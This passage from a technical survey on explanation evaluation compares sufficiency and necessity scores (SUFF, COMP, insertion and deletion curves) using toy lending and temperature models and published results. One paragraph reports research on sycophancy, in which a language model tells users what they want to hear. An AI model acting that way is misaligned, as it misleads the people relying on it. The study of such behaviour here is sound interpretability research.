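SUFF(A) − SUFF(B) = [J(A) − J(B)] − [COMP(A) − COMP(B)]

Suppose that A has the higher COMP and is therefore better on necessity. If the rankings match, A also has the lower SUFF, and the left-hand side is negative. The ranking reverses when the left-hand side is positive, which happens exactly when

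J(A) − J(B) > COMP(A) − COMP(B) > 0

Strong interactions therefore reverse the ranking only if they are stronger for one rationale than for the other by more than the lead in COMP. Evaluators can use this condition to identify COMP leads that SUFF cannot reverse. For example, if the J values for an input never differ by more than 0.1, a rationale that leads by 0.2 on COMP also leads on SUFF by at least 0.1.

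The two scores can never rank a rationale and its complement in opposite orders. The definition of J is symmetric in R and Rᶜ, so J(R) = J(Rᶜ). For example, if the plot phrase has a better COMP than the rest of the review, it must also have a better SUFF. The scores can rank two rationales in opposite orders only if the rationales overlap or some features are in neither.

All of this depends on using the same removal method for both scores. The two RISE curves use different baselines, so s(R) and s(Rᶜ) come from different scoring functions, and a reversal can appear without any interaction.

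### A model with two routes to the same answer

The clearest reversal comes from a model with four features. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have a steady salary (feature 1) and low debts (feature 2), or a guarantor (feature 3) and collateral (feature 4). The model outputs 1 if the applicant has both features in at least one pair, and 0 otherwise. The applicant in this example has all four features.

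One explanation highlights the salary and the low debts, {1, 2}. These are enough for approval, so SUFF is 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible value. But without them the lender still approves because of the guarantor and collateral, so COMP is also 1 − 1 = 0, the worst possible value.

Another explanation highlights the salary and the guarantor, {1, 3}. These two features complete neither pair, so the lender refuses an applicant who has only them, and SUFF is 1, the worst possible value. Removing them breaks both pairs, so the lender refuses again, and COMP is 1, the best possible value.

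Since T is 1, J is −1 for {1, 2} and 1 for {1, 3}. When adding a feature never lowers the score, SUFF and COMP both lie between 0 and T, so J lies between −T and T. The two rationales are at opposite ends of that range, so no model of this kind can produce a larger reversal.

Both explanations describe the model correctly. The salary and low debts complete one route to approval, while removing the salary and guarantor closes both routes. Such conflicts are common among two-feature rationales. The four features form six pairs, and of the fifteen possible comparisons between pairs, eight are reversals and seven are ties. Rationales of other lengths don't conflict, because any single feature gets the worst possible result on both scores and any three features get the best.

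The insertion and deletion curves also rank explanations in opposite orders. The order 1, 2, 3, 4 has insertion scores of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1 and deletion scores of 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the area under each curve is 0.625. The order 1, 3, 2, 4 has insertion scores of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 and deletion scores of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so both areas are 0.375. Because a large area is good for insertion and a small area is good for deletion, the first order is better on insertion and the second is better on deletion. Of the 24 possible orders, the eight that begin with a complete pair have the same areas as the first order, and the other sixteen have the same areas as the second. So no order is best on both curves, unlike in the points example.

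This model contains both kinds of interaction, since the features within a pair need each other and the two pairs are redundant. Two small models from Edin and colleagues' paper show that either kind is enough by itself. In the "OR" model, the score is 0.7 if feature 1 or feature 2 is present, plus 0.3 if feature 3 or feature 4 is present. In the "AND" model, the score is 0.7 if features 1 and 2 are both present, plus 0.3 if features 3 and 4 are both present. Applying the formulas to the same two rationales gives:

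| Model | Rationale | SUFF (lower is better) | COMP (higher is better) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes | {1, 2} | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Two routes | {1, 3} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | {1, 2} | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| OR | {1, 3} | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| AND | {1, 2} | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| AND | {1, 3} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the OR model, {1, 3} has the better SUFF because it contains one feature from each redundant pair, and {1, 2} has the better COMP because it contains every copy of the more valuable evidence. In the AND model, both rankings are reversed. Edin and colleagues averaged each metric over the four removal steps and searched all feature orders for the best score. For the OR model, they found a best COMP of 0.6 and a best SUFF of 0.325. No order achieves both, because every order with a COMP of 0.6 has a SUFF of 0.4.

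### A proof that covers three metrics

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of SUFF, COMP and infidelity (which measures how well an attribution predicts changes in the score) can rank explanations in opposite orders. They call two metrics *rank-non-equivalent* if, for at least one model score and one input, the metrics rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite strict orders. The proof needs only one example for each pair of metrics, and they find all three in a single model.

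The model has four features, all present in the input, and the tests remove a feature by setting it to zero. The full input scores 20, while an empty input or any single feature on its own scores 0. Removing only feature 1 lowers the full score by 12, and removing only feature 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The example compares three attributions, and SUFF and COMP use the top two features of each.

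| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | SUFF (lower is better) | COMP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | {1, 2} | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | {2, 3} | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | {3, 4} | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three attributions does best on one metric. Infidelity here tests removing one feature at a time, so the attribution that lists the four individual drops gets a perfect score. But the effects of removing features one at a time don't determine the effect of removing two together, and this attribution's top two features do worst on both SUFF and COMP, because features 1 and 2 score only 1 out of 20 without the others.

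SUFF and COMP rank {2, 3} and {3, 4} in opposite orders. Features 2 and 3 score 7 on their own, and their complement, {1, 4}, scores 5, so J is 20 − 7 − 5 + 0 = 8. Features 3 and 4 score 6, and their complement, {1, 2}, scores 1, so J is 20 − 6 − 1 + 0 = 13. Since T is 20, SUFF and COMP sum to 28 for {2, 3} and 33 for {3, 4}, as the identity requires. {3, 4} is better on COMP by 4, but its J is higher by 5, so it is worse on SUFF by 1. The table also satisfies the complement identity. {1, 2} and {3, 4} are complements, so the SUFF of each equals the COMP of the other, and {3, 4} is better on both scores.

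Shanklin and colleagues chose a monotone score, meaning that adding a feature never lowers it. This rules out the objection that reversals happen only in models that respond perversely to evidence. They also note that dividing the scores by 20 turns them into valid probabilities without changing any ranking. On that scale, the rationales {2, 3} and {3, 4} have SUFF values of 0.65 and 0.70 and COMP values of 0.75 and 0.95. This reversal is much milder than the one in the two-route model, since both rationales do poorly on SUFF and fairly well on COMP.

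A proof of this kind shows that SUFF and COMP can rank explanations differently, even for a well-behaved model. It doesn't measure how often the rankings differ in practice, because it uses a model built to make them differ.

### Reversals in published results

In the results that DeYoung and colleagues published for attention, gradients and LIME, average COMP and average SUFF rank two methods in opposite orders in several cases. Gradients had a better average COMP than attention on all seven text datasets, but attention had a better average SUFF on five of them. On film reviews, COMP was 0.142 for gradients and 0.129 for attention, while SUFF, where lower is better, was 0.112 for gradients and 0.097 for attention. The identity also applies to averages, and T cancels because both methods explain the same model on the same texts. The average J was therefore higher for gradients by (0.142 +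 0.112) − (0.129 + 0.097) = 0.028.

These five are the only reversals among the 21 comparisons, which cover each pair of the three methods on seven datasets. LIME beat attention on both scores on every dataset, and it beat gradients on both scores on all but one, where gradients won on both. In the five reversals, attention led gradients on SUFF by at most 0.015, and the published table gives no margins of error, so some of the reversals could be noise.

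For images, *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that RISE did best on insertion while the paper's own method, which scores image patches by a measure of statistical dependence, did best on deletion. The paper attributes the split to the shape of the heatmaps. A sharp map highlights the most important region early, so the deletion curve drops quickly, while a diffuse map also includes secondary evidence, which helps the insertion curve. Changing the grid of patches produced the same split within one method. When the grid went from coarse to finer, the insertion area worsened from 0.402 to 0.340 and the deletion area improved from 0.097 to 0.090.

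Averages like these can't show how many individual predictions have reversed rankings. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.3 on COMP and 0.1 on SUFF for one text, while B beats A by 0.1 on COMP and 0.3 on SUFF for another. Both scores favor the same method on each text, but on average A leads by 0.1 on COMP and B leads by 0.1 on SUFF. Averages can also hide reversals that run in opposite directions on different texts. Counting reversals requires comparing the methods on each input separately. *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) defines its necessity ranking for individual images, and ranks one attribution above another if its deletion-style score on that image is lower. It also proposes a complementary sufficiency ranking.

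## Redundant features: enough on their own, yet not needed

Two features are *redundant* when either can stand in for the other, so the prediction survives the loss of one of them. The simplest case is a model that scores 1 if feature 1 or feature 2 is present and 0 if both are missing. Compare it with a model that scores 1 only if feature 1 and feature 2 are both present. An input with both features scores 1 under either model, but a rationale consisting of feature 1 alone gets opposite results:

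| Model | Score with only feature 1 | Score without feature 1 | SUFF | COMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Or" | 1 | 1 | 0 (best) | 0 (worst) |
| "And" | 0 | 0 | 1 (worst) | 1 (best) |

Features 1 and 2 get the same scores. Each is enough but not needed under the "or" model, and needed but not enough under the "and" model, so neither does well on both tests in either model.

A model can behave as an "or" on some inputs and as an "and" on others, so features can be redundant even when the rule contains no "or". Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, trained neural networks on logical rules such as "and" and "or" and worked out which inputs settle each output. An "and" rule outputs 1 only if every condition holds, but one failed condition is enough for a 0. For example, if a lender requires a steady salary and low debts, an approved applicant needed both. An applicant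 who fails both conditions has two redundant reasons for refusal, because fixing one would leave the other.

### A model with a duplicated feature

Tables of real data often hold the same information twice. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, give the example of a temperature recorded in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Suppose features 1 and 2 are two such readings, feature 3 is humidity, and the model score is

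s = 0.8 max(z₁, z₂) + 0.2 z₃

where each z is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if we remove it. One temperature reading is worth 0.8 and a second adds nothing. With all three features present, the score is 1.

| Rationale | SUFF (lower is better) | COMP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {1} or {2} | 0.2 | 0 |
| {3} | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| {1, 2} | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| {1, 3} or {2, 3} | 0 | 0.2 |

Among single features, COMP ranks humidity first, because removing one temperature reading doesn't change the score while the other remains. SUFF ranks a temperature reading first, because it brings the score to 0.8 by itself. Among pairs, COMP ranks the two temperature readings above one reading plus humidity (0.8 against 0.2). SUFF reverses that order (0.2 against 0, where lower is better).

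A rationale therefore does well on a necessity test if it includes every copy of the evidence, since any copy left in the input keeps the score up. It does well on a sufficiency test if it includes one copy and uses the remaining space for different evidence. If the rationale is too short to hold every copy, COMP gives the copies no credit, which is why humidity outranked temperature. The interaction term J is −0.8 for every rationale in the table that separates the copies and zero for those that keep them together.

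### How attribution methods treat copies

*Leave-one-out* attribution removes each feature in turn and records the fall in the score. For this model it gives 0, 0 and 0.2, the COMP values for single features. A reader would conclude from these values that the model ignores temperature.

*Shapley values*, which come from game theory and which the popular SHAP method estimates, are 0.4 for each temperature reading and 0.2 for humidity. To compute them, we add the features to an empty input in every possible order and average how much each one raises the score. Humidity always adds 0.2. The Celsius reading adds 0.8 in the half of the orders where it comes before the Fahrenheit reading and nothing otherwise, so its average is 0.4.

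Watson and colleagues describe a Shapley value as a feature's average contribution to the sufficiency of a set. If the removal method stays the same, it is also the feature's average contribution to necessity, because the average covers every order in which features can be added. Reversing an order turns the steps that add features to an empty input into steps that remove them from the full one. A Shapley value of 0.4 thus averages cases in which the reading supplies 0.8 and cases in which it supplies nothing, which can't be seen from the value alone.

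The split also depends on how many copies there are. With five temperature readings instead of two, each gets 0.8 / 5 = 0.16, which is less than humidity's 0.2. Humidity then ranks first, although temperature still accounts for 0.8 of the score. A one-feature rationale based on that ranking would contain only humidity and have a SUFF of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for any one of the temperature readings.

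With two readings, we can also compare how each method orders the features. The last row lists one reading, then humidity, then the other reading.

| Order of features | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (Shapley values) | 0.700 | 0.567 |
| 3, 1, 2 (leave-one-out) | 0.567 | 0.700 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.767 | 0.767 |

Leave-one-out measures exactly how necessary each feature is, yet its order does worse than the Shapley order on deletion, which is a necessity test. It ranks the two copies last because neither is needed while the other is present. Once humidity has been removed, removing the first copy still has no effect. The Shapley order has the best possible deletion area and the order in the last row has the best possible insertion area, but no order has both.

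Schwenke and Atzmueller warn about this effect in removal tests that start with the most relevant features. If a method highlights only a minimal set of evidence, the redundant evidence left in the input makes the curve fall less steeply. They chose to remove the least relevant features first, reasoning that this copes better with redundancy. The test then doesn't penalise an explanation for listing only one copy, but it can't detect the omission either. In the temperature model, the ranking that scores best on this test treats the second reading as the least relevant feature, below humidity.

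Sengupta and colleagues suggest an axiom for how explanations should treat a copied feature. As one feature comes closer to duplicating another, the original explanation with the copy's entry deleted should converge to the explanation of an input in which the pair is merged into a single feature. Merging the temperature readings gives attributions of 0.8 for temperature and 0.2 for humidity. Deleting one reading from the Shapley values leaves 0.4 and 0.2, and deleting one from the leave-one-out values leaves 0 and 0.2, so both methods fail. The verdict on Shapley values depends on deleting the copy's share. Adding the two shares together instead gives 0.8 and 0.2, as merging does.

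### Minimal sufficient sets and minimal changes

Logic-based explanations use minimal sets of features instead of scores. An abductive explanation is a set whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a set whose values can be changed to alter the prediction. Alexey Ignatiev and colleagues showed in 2020 that the contrastive explanations are the minimal *hitting sets* of the abductive ones, meaning the minimal sets that share at least one feature with every abductive explanation. The reverse also holds, so each collection determines the other.

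If altering the features in a set C changes the prediction, C must overlap every sufficient set. Otherwise, the features in some sufficient set S would all keep their values while the prediction changed, which contradicts the sufficiency of S. Conversely, if C overlaps every sufficient set, the features outside C contain no sufficient set. They can't guarantee the prediction, so some alteration of C changes it.

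For the lender who accepts either a salary and low debts (features 1 and 2) or a guarantor and collateral (3 and 4), the two lists are:

- abductive: {1, 2} and {3, 4}
- contrastive: {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}

The abductive sets are the two pairs with a perfect SUFF, and the contrastive sets are the four pairs with a perfect COMP, each made up of one feature from each route to approval. The removal tests match the logic here because each feature is either present or absent and adding one never hurts the applicant, so the worst change to any feature is removing it.

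The temperature model has a graded score, so we need a cut-off before we can speak of a prediction changing.

| The prediction holds if s is at least | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | {1}, {2} | {1, 2} |
| 0.9 | {1, 3}, {2, 3} | {3}, {1, 2} |

Humidity is irrelevant at a cut-off of 0.5. At 0.9, it is part of every abductive explanation and is a contrastive explanation by itself. At this higher cut-off, the pair that scores best on SUFF, {1, 3}, is a correct abductive explanation, and the pair that scores best on COMP, {1, 2}, is a correct contrastive one.

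The full list of either kind of explanation determines the other list, but a single rationale gives only one entry from one list. The lists can also differ greatly in length. If the lender accepted any of ten non-overlapping pairs of features, an applicant with all twenty features would have ten abductive explanations and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 contrastive ones.

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) proposed *sufficient input subsets*, minimal sets of features that support the same decision even when all the others are missing. They found these subsets by backward selection, which removes features from the input, and demonstrated the method on networks trained on text, images and genomic data. One input can have several such subsets. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) sets out the conditions for a collection of subsets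 that share no features. Each subset must reach a score threshold by itself, none may contain a smaller subset that also reaches it, and the features left after removing the whole collection must not reach it.

The last condition tests whether the collection as a whole is necessary, although no single subset has to be. With a threshold of 0.5, the collection for the temperature model is {1} and {2}, and the leftover humidity scores only 0.2. The collection shows that the model has two separate grounds for its prediction. With a threshold of 0.9, however, both sufficient sets need humidity, and disjoint subsets can't share it. The search finds {1, 3} and stops without listing the leftover Fahrenheit reading, which scores 0.8. Disjoint subsets can therefore miss redundancy between sufficient sets that share a feature.

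### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Another approach asks how often a feature is needed or enough over a range of inputs. Pearl's probability of necessity, the chance that y would have failed without x, has a counterpart for sufficiency, the chance that y would occur if we brought about x, given that neither has occurred:

nec(x, y) = P(y′ₓ′ | x, y)

suf(x, y) = P(yₓ | x′, y′)

A prime marks the absence of x or y, and a subscript marks an intervention, so yₓ means that y occurs after we make x true.

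Watson and colleagues use ordinary conditional probabilities. For a model f, an outcome y and a condition c, such as "the Celsius reading is present", they define

PS(c, y) = P(f(z) = y | c holds)

PN(c, y) = P(c holds | f(z) = y)

Here z is an input drawn from a chosen distribution, which they call the context. The two pairs of definitions can disagree completely about a copied feature. For example, the temperature model with a cut-off of 0.5 predicts "yes" whenever at least one reading is present. In one context, each reading is present half the time, independently of the other. In a second context, both readings are present half the time and both are missing otherwise.

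| Measure for the Celsius reading | Independent readings | Readings always together |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, both definitions | 1 | 1 |
| Necessity, Watson and colleagues | 2/3 | 1 |
| Necessity, Pearl | 1/2 | 0 |

When the readings always occur together, every "yes" comes with a Celsius reading, so that reading's necessity is 1 under Watson and colleagues' definition. But removing it alone never changes the answer, so its necessity is 0 under Pearl's. COMP for one reading resembles Pearl's measure because it also relies on an intervention. Watson and colleagues point out that Pearl's necessity is, in their terms, a kind of sufficiency, because it measures whether the absence of x is enough for the other outcome.

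They also define the necessity of a list of conditions as the share of "yes" cases in which at least one condition on the list holds. With independent readings, listing only the Celsius reading gives a necessity of 2/3, and listing both readings gives 1. Their algorithm, LENS, finds every minimal condition whose sufficiency reaches a threshold and reports the necessity of the whole list. Raising the threshold removes conditions from the list, which lowers its necessity. An explanation can therefore list each copy as an alternative and still be scored for covering all of them, which COMP for a single reading can't do.

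One of their examples shows that two features can each be enough without being redundant. A network trained on film reviews labelled "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. They report that "choose" alone was enough for that label when a placeholder replaced every other word, and so was "even". Yet replacing either word alone flipped the prediction, which wouldn't happen in an "or" model. The remaining words must raise the score for "positive", so "even" is enough when all the other words are replaced, but not when only "choose" is. The rule that redundant features are sufficient but not necessary assumes that adding evidence never lowers the score, and trained networks don't always behave that way. By the logical standard, neither word was sufficient, because the prediction changed while that word stayed in place.

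### Overdetermination

Philosophers call an outcome *overdetermined* when each of two causes was enough to produce it. The usual example is two marksmen who hit a victim at the same moment. A cause passes the *but-for* test if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Neither shot passes, but it would be odd to conclude that neither killed him. Leave-one-out attribution has the same problem with the two temperature readings.

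*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Tan and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition of *actual cause* from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that handles such cases. Roughly, a feature value is an actual cause if we can set some of the other features so that the outcome depends on it. If we remove the Fahrenheit reading, the prediction depends on the Celsius one, so the Celsius reading is an actual cause. By the same reasoning, so is the Fahrenheit reading.

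The wider definition distinguishes less well between features. In one example from Mothilal and colleagues, a model outputs 1 if 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5, and all three features equal 1. Every feature is an actual cause of the output, so the definition doesn't separate x₁ from the other two. The but-for test picks out only x₁. It misses x₂ and x₃ because they are redundant with each other, and removing either one alone leaves the total at 0.5. They therefore use the but-for test to separate the features' contributions.

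### Evidence from trained models

Mothilal and colleagues tested whether the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest are necessary or sufficient. They used models trained on three financial datasets, Adult-Income (8 features), LendingClub (8) and German-Credit (20), and explained 200 predictions for each. Their tests use counterfactual examples, altered inputs that receive a different prediction. To measure necessity, they allowed two search methods to change only one top-ranked feature and counted how often they found a counterfactual. To measure sufficiency, they held that feature fixed, allowed changes to all the others, and recorded how far the success rate fell.

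In German-Credit, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three almost always produced a counterfactual. The pattern was weaker in Adult-Income, but there too the features outside the top three yielded more counterfactuals than any one of the top three. Sufficiency was close to zero in both datasets, because the search could nearly always flip the prediction with the top feature held fixed.

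LendingClub was different because one feature dominates it, a loan grade that the lender assigns from a combination of factors. LIME ranked the grade first for 98% of the predictions and SHAP for 73%. Altering LIME's top feature was nearly always enough to produce one counterfactual, but the search succeeded less often when it had to find several different ones. Even with such a dominant feature, sufficiency stayed below 20% with DiCE, which searches for varied counterfactuals.

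These figures make the top features look worse than they may be. The necessity comparison sets one feature against five others in the smaller datasets and seventeen in German-Credit, and a search that can alter seventeen features has far more ways to succeed. The sufficiency test is also much harsher than SUFF, because it looks for any combination of values that flips the prediction, while SUFF tries one neutral replacement. The results also don't match the pattern that redundancy produces. A copied feature should fail on necessity and pass on sufficiency, but these features mostly failed on both. A model that adds up many small contributions could produce the same results without any redundancy.

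The study gives better evidence that sufficiency and necessity favour different features. Mothilal and colleagues also ranked features by how often counterfactuals changed them, a measure of necessity. In German-Credit, the two features that DiCE changed most ranked 13th and 18th on average under LIME, and this happened for 98% of the predictions. The correlation between DiCE's importance scores and those of LIME or SHAP was below 0.25 and sometimes negative.

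Large language models show a similar split when they explain their own decisions. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked eight configurations of Claude, GPT and Gemini models to match 100 invented clients with financial advisers and to rate 100 invented prompts for risk. Each model named the three features that had most influenced its decision. The researchers measured each feature's necessity by how often changing it changed the decision, and its sufficiency by how often the decision stayed the same when they kept that feature and masked or removed the other changeable ones. They ran each altered input three times.

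Across the models, the necessity and sufficiency rankings of the named features correlated at 0.18 to 0.35 in the adviser task and 0.38 to 0.87 in the risk task. Redundancy could plausibly explain the weak agreement in the adviser task, because a client profile includes investible assets, net worth and income, which overlap. But the removal methods could also explain it. In the adviser task, the necessity test swapped a value for a very different one, while the sufficiency test replaced the other values with "unknown". In the risk task, where the rankings agreed more closely, both tests deleted pieces of text. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

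The widest gap between sufficiency and necessity is in *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which studies sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The paper looks for a few directions in the model's internal activations that carry each of three forms of sycophancy. These directions are parts of the model's processing rather than features of an input, but the same two tests apply. Sufficiency was 0.86, 0.98 and 0.40 for the three forms, while necessity was at most 0.063, 0.008 and 0.012. The directions could largely reproduce the first two forms, yet removing them hardly changed what the model was about to write. Part of the gap comes from how necessity is scored. The score takes the effect of removing the chosen directions and the effect of wiping out a whole layer, subtracts the effect of removing random directions from each, and divides the first result by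 the second. A small score is therefore likely even for directions that matter.

Schwenke and Atzmueller controlled how much redundancy there was, which none of these studies did. They built 21 datasets from "and", "or" and "exactly one" rules and added inputs that never affect the answer. They tested 14 attribution methods, mainly on networks that had learned the rules perfectly. One measure was how often a method scored a needed feature below the highest-scoring irrelevant one. Averaged over the datasets, with each class given equal weight, this happened in 26% of cases for Integrated Gradients, the best method, and in 53% for the worst.

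Many of the methods made more of these mistakes when the features were all needed together than when they were redundant. Grad-CAM, a heatmap method for image networks, was among the few that did worse with redundant features. Redundancy made an explanation easier to get right when a minimal set was enough, because a method had several chances to highlight a correct copy. Much of that advantage disappeared on a second measure, which counts every relevant feature a method misses.

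In October 2026, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues reported tests with planted near-duplicates in *MCIR*. Their method ranks features for a whole dataset, not for one prediction. It measures how much information a feature gives about the model's output beyond what its most closely related features already give, then divides by a quantity based on the information in the whole group. Duplicated features scored lower, as intended, and the method's advantage over its rivals was clearest in these tests. Comparisons on real data were mixed. They were testing their own method, and the result on duplicates follows closely from how they defined the score.

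The score also shows that the treatment of copies is still unsettled. If two features are exact copies, neither adds anything beyond the other, so both get zero. Leave-one-out gives the two temperature readings the same scores, and a ranking based on them would put humidity first. These zeros also conflict with the axiom that the same researchers proposed in February, because merging the two readings would give temperature a high score, while deleting one of the original entries would leave a zero.

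Sengupta and colleagues use a simpler remedy when they compare rankings. They group features with a correlation of at least 0.85 and measure the overlap between lists of groups as well as between lists of features. In the temperature model, the rationales {1, 3} and {2, 3} share one of three features, an overlap of 1/3, but they cover the same two groups, an overlap of 1. If we also remove and restore the two temperature readings together, the model becomes additive, with 0.8 for temperature and 0.2 for humidity, and SUFF and COMP rank the groups in the same order.

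## How the method of removing features changes both scores

In the examples so far, each feature was either present or absent, so a reversal in ranking between SUFF and COMP showed something about the model, such as redundant evidence. In an image, a removed pixel has to be replaced with something, so the score depends partly on how the model responds to the altered image, and that response alone can reverse a ranking.

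### Nearly empty and nearly complete inputs

If a rationale covers 10% of an image, the sufficiency test replaces 90% of the pixels and the necessity test replaces 10%. The insertion and deletion curves differ in a similar way, because after a few steps insertion has restored very little of the image and deletion has left almost all of it intact. A good explanation gains much of its advantage in these early steps, so that advantage depends on the model's behaviour on very different images in the two tests.

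A nearly empty image is usually *out of distribution*, meaning it is unlike anything in the model's training data. A classifier trained on whole photographs won't necessarily respond sensibly to a patch of fur on a grey background.

The four-token model from earlier shows how this can reverse a ranking. Its full score is 0.9, of which the first two tokens contribute 0.4 and 0.2. Suppose the model still adds up the contributions correctly when at most one token is missing, but behaves erratically when only one token is left. It scores the first token alone at 0.3 instead of 0.5, and the second alone at 0.5 instead of 0.3. The first token is still better on necessity, with a COMP of 0.4 against 0.2, but the second is now better on sufficiency because its SUFF is lower, at 0.4 against 0.6.

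On nearly complete texts, the model adds the tokens' contributions without any interaction between them. The interaction term J is nevertheless 0.2 for the first token and −0.2 for the second, which would wrongly suggest that the first token depends on the others and that the second is redundant with them. J is computed from the model's scores on inputs with features removed, so it can't distinguish interactions between features from errors the model makes when most of the text is missing.

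Scores can be arbitrary when removing features produces an out-of-distribution input. Picard and colleagues cite a 2021 argument by Hase, Xie and Bansal that a model's output on such an input depends on its built-in tendencies and on the random numbers used to start its training. Users don't expect an explanation, or its score, to reflect either. The same explanation could get different SUFF scores from two copies of a classifier that agree on every ordinary photograph.

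At each step, Picard and colleagues also measured the distance from the altered image to the nearest training image in the classifier's internal representation. On average, strongly out-of-distribution images contributed 80% of the insertion score but 20% of the deletion score. The researchers conclude that insertion mainly measures how a model handles unfamiliar images, and that deletion could be reliable if the baseline really removed the information.

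### A reversal without any interaction

The choice of baseline can reverse a ranking of features even when the model makes no errors. Take a model that adds two features, s = z₁ + z₂, and an input of (0.9, 0.5). Suppose the deletion test sets removed features to zero, while the insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the input with the values (0.8, 0.1). Deleting z₁ lowers the score by 0.9 and deleting z₂ lowers it by 0.5, so the deletion test ranks z₁ first. The insertion test ranks z₂ first, because restoring z₂ raises the score by 0.4 and restoring z₁ raises it by only 0.1.

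Deleting feature 1 first lowers the score from 1.4 to 0.5, and deleting feature 2 first lowers it only to 0.9, so deletion favours the explanation that ranks feature 1 first. Insertion starts from 0.9. Restoring feature 1 first raises the score to 1.0, and restoring feature 2 first raises it to 1.3, so insertion favours the explanation that ranks feature 2 first. The model is additive, and J is zero under either baseline.

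| Removed features become | Feature ranked first | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| (0, 0) | 2 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| (0.8, 0.1) | 1 | 1.225 | 1.075 |
| (0.8, 0.1) | 2 | 1.075 | 1.225 |

When both tests use the same baseline, deletion and insertion agree, as they must for an additive score. But the ranking depends on which baseline they use. In an additive model with these weights, a feature contributes the difference between its value and its replacement. Features 1 and 2 contribute 0.9 and 0.5 when replaced with zero, so feature 1 ranks first, but 0.1 and 0.4 when replaced with the blur, so feature 2 does. Feature 1 is like a bright pixel in a bright patch of sky, which blurring hardly changes. Neither ranking is wrong, because each compares the input with a different baseline.

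The original RISE insertion and deletion curves use different baselines. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a disagreement between published insertion and deletion scores until they have checked that both curves used the same baseline.

The best order also depends on the baseline for linear models in general, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the products. With a zero baseline, a feature's contribution is its weight times its value. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, ranks features by this product. Picard and colleagues argue that if the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, the best order depends only on the weights. They say the optimal methods in that case are plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

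Their proof for the noise case has the order backwards. The noise averages 0.5, so it raises the score whenever a feature's weight is positive, and disturbing the features with the most negative weights first gives the smallest deletion area. The general conclusion still holds, because the best order depends on the weights under noise and on weight times value under a zero baseline. In the two-feature model both weights are 1, so noise raises the expected score from 1.4 to 1.9 and then to 2.4, whichever feature is disturbed first.

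The same team then tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They tried 11 baselines, including constant colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and images with part of their frequency content scrambled. The deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly from one baseline to another, while the insertion ranking was much more stable. A researcher could therefore pick a baseline that favours a particular method in the deletion ranking.

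They don't treat this stability as an advantage of insertion. Every insertion curve starts from an image unlike those the classifier was trained on, and the methods that score best are those that make the image resemble the training images in the fewest steps. If this process is similar for all baselines, the ranking will be too, even if it has little to do with which pixels the classifier uses on the intact photograph. Insertion rankings were also less stable on a vision transformer, a classifier with a different architecture.

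Choosing a different baseline may not solve the problem, because Picard and colleagues found a trade-off among the existing ones. The baselines that removed information most effectively also pushed images furthest from the training data. The baselines were not neutral either, since the classifier confidently predicted some class in most cases even when the image consisted entirely of the baseline.

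A generative model can fill a removed region with realistic content, but this may put back the evidence that the test is meant to remove. Picard and colleagues use the well-known example of a classifier that separates huskies from wolves by detecting snow. If the evaluator removes the snow, a generative model fills the gap with more snow, because the rest of the image shows a dog in a winter scene. If the evaluator removes the dog, the model fills that gap with snow too.

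Their own solution is to make a separate baseline image for each classifier by adjusting an image until the activations just before the last layer are close to zero. The last layer then receives almost no information. This baseline achieved a better balance between removing information and staying near the training data. That is encouraging but not surprising, because their measure of information removal also rewards near-zero activations.

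### How often image benchmarks disagree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested the metrics on one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in an image without using the network. For each of 10,000 test images, they removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, both most relevant first (MoRF) and least relevant first (LeRF). They replaced the pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

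The two removal orders gave opposite rankings. When removed pixels were filled with the average colour, gradient times input had the best MoRF score and the worst LeRF score. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance backwards through the network, had the best LeRF scores. The edge detector therefore scored among the best on a sufficiency test, even though its map contains no information about the network. When removed pixels were filled with random colours, SHAP replaced gradient times input as the best method on MoRF.

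Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes for the reversal, one of which concerns removal. Maps that resemble an edge detector's output give low relevance to large areas of uniform colour. Painting these areas in the average colour destroys little information, so the maps do well on LeRF. They do badly on MoRF because painting over the pixels along an edge changes its contrast but leaves the edge visible. Both edge-like methods did better on MoRF with random colours, which destroy edges more thoroughly.

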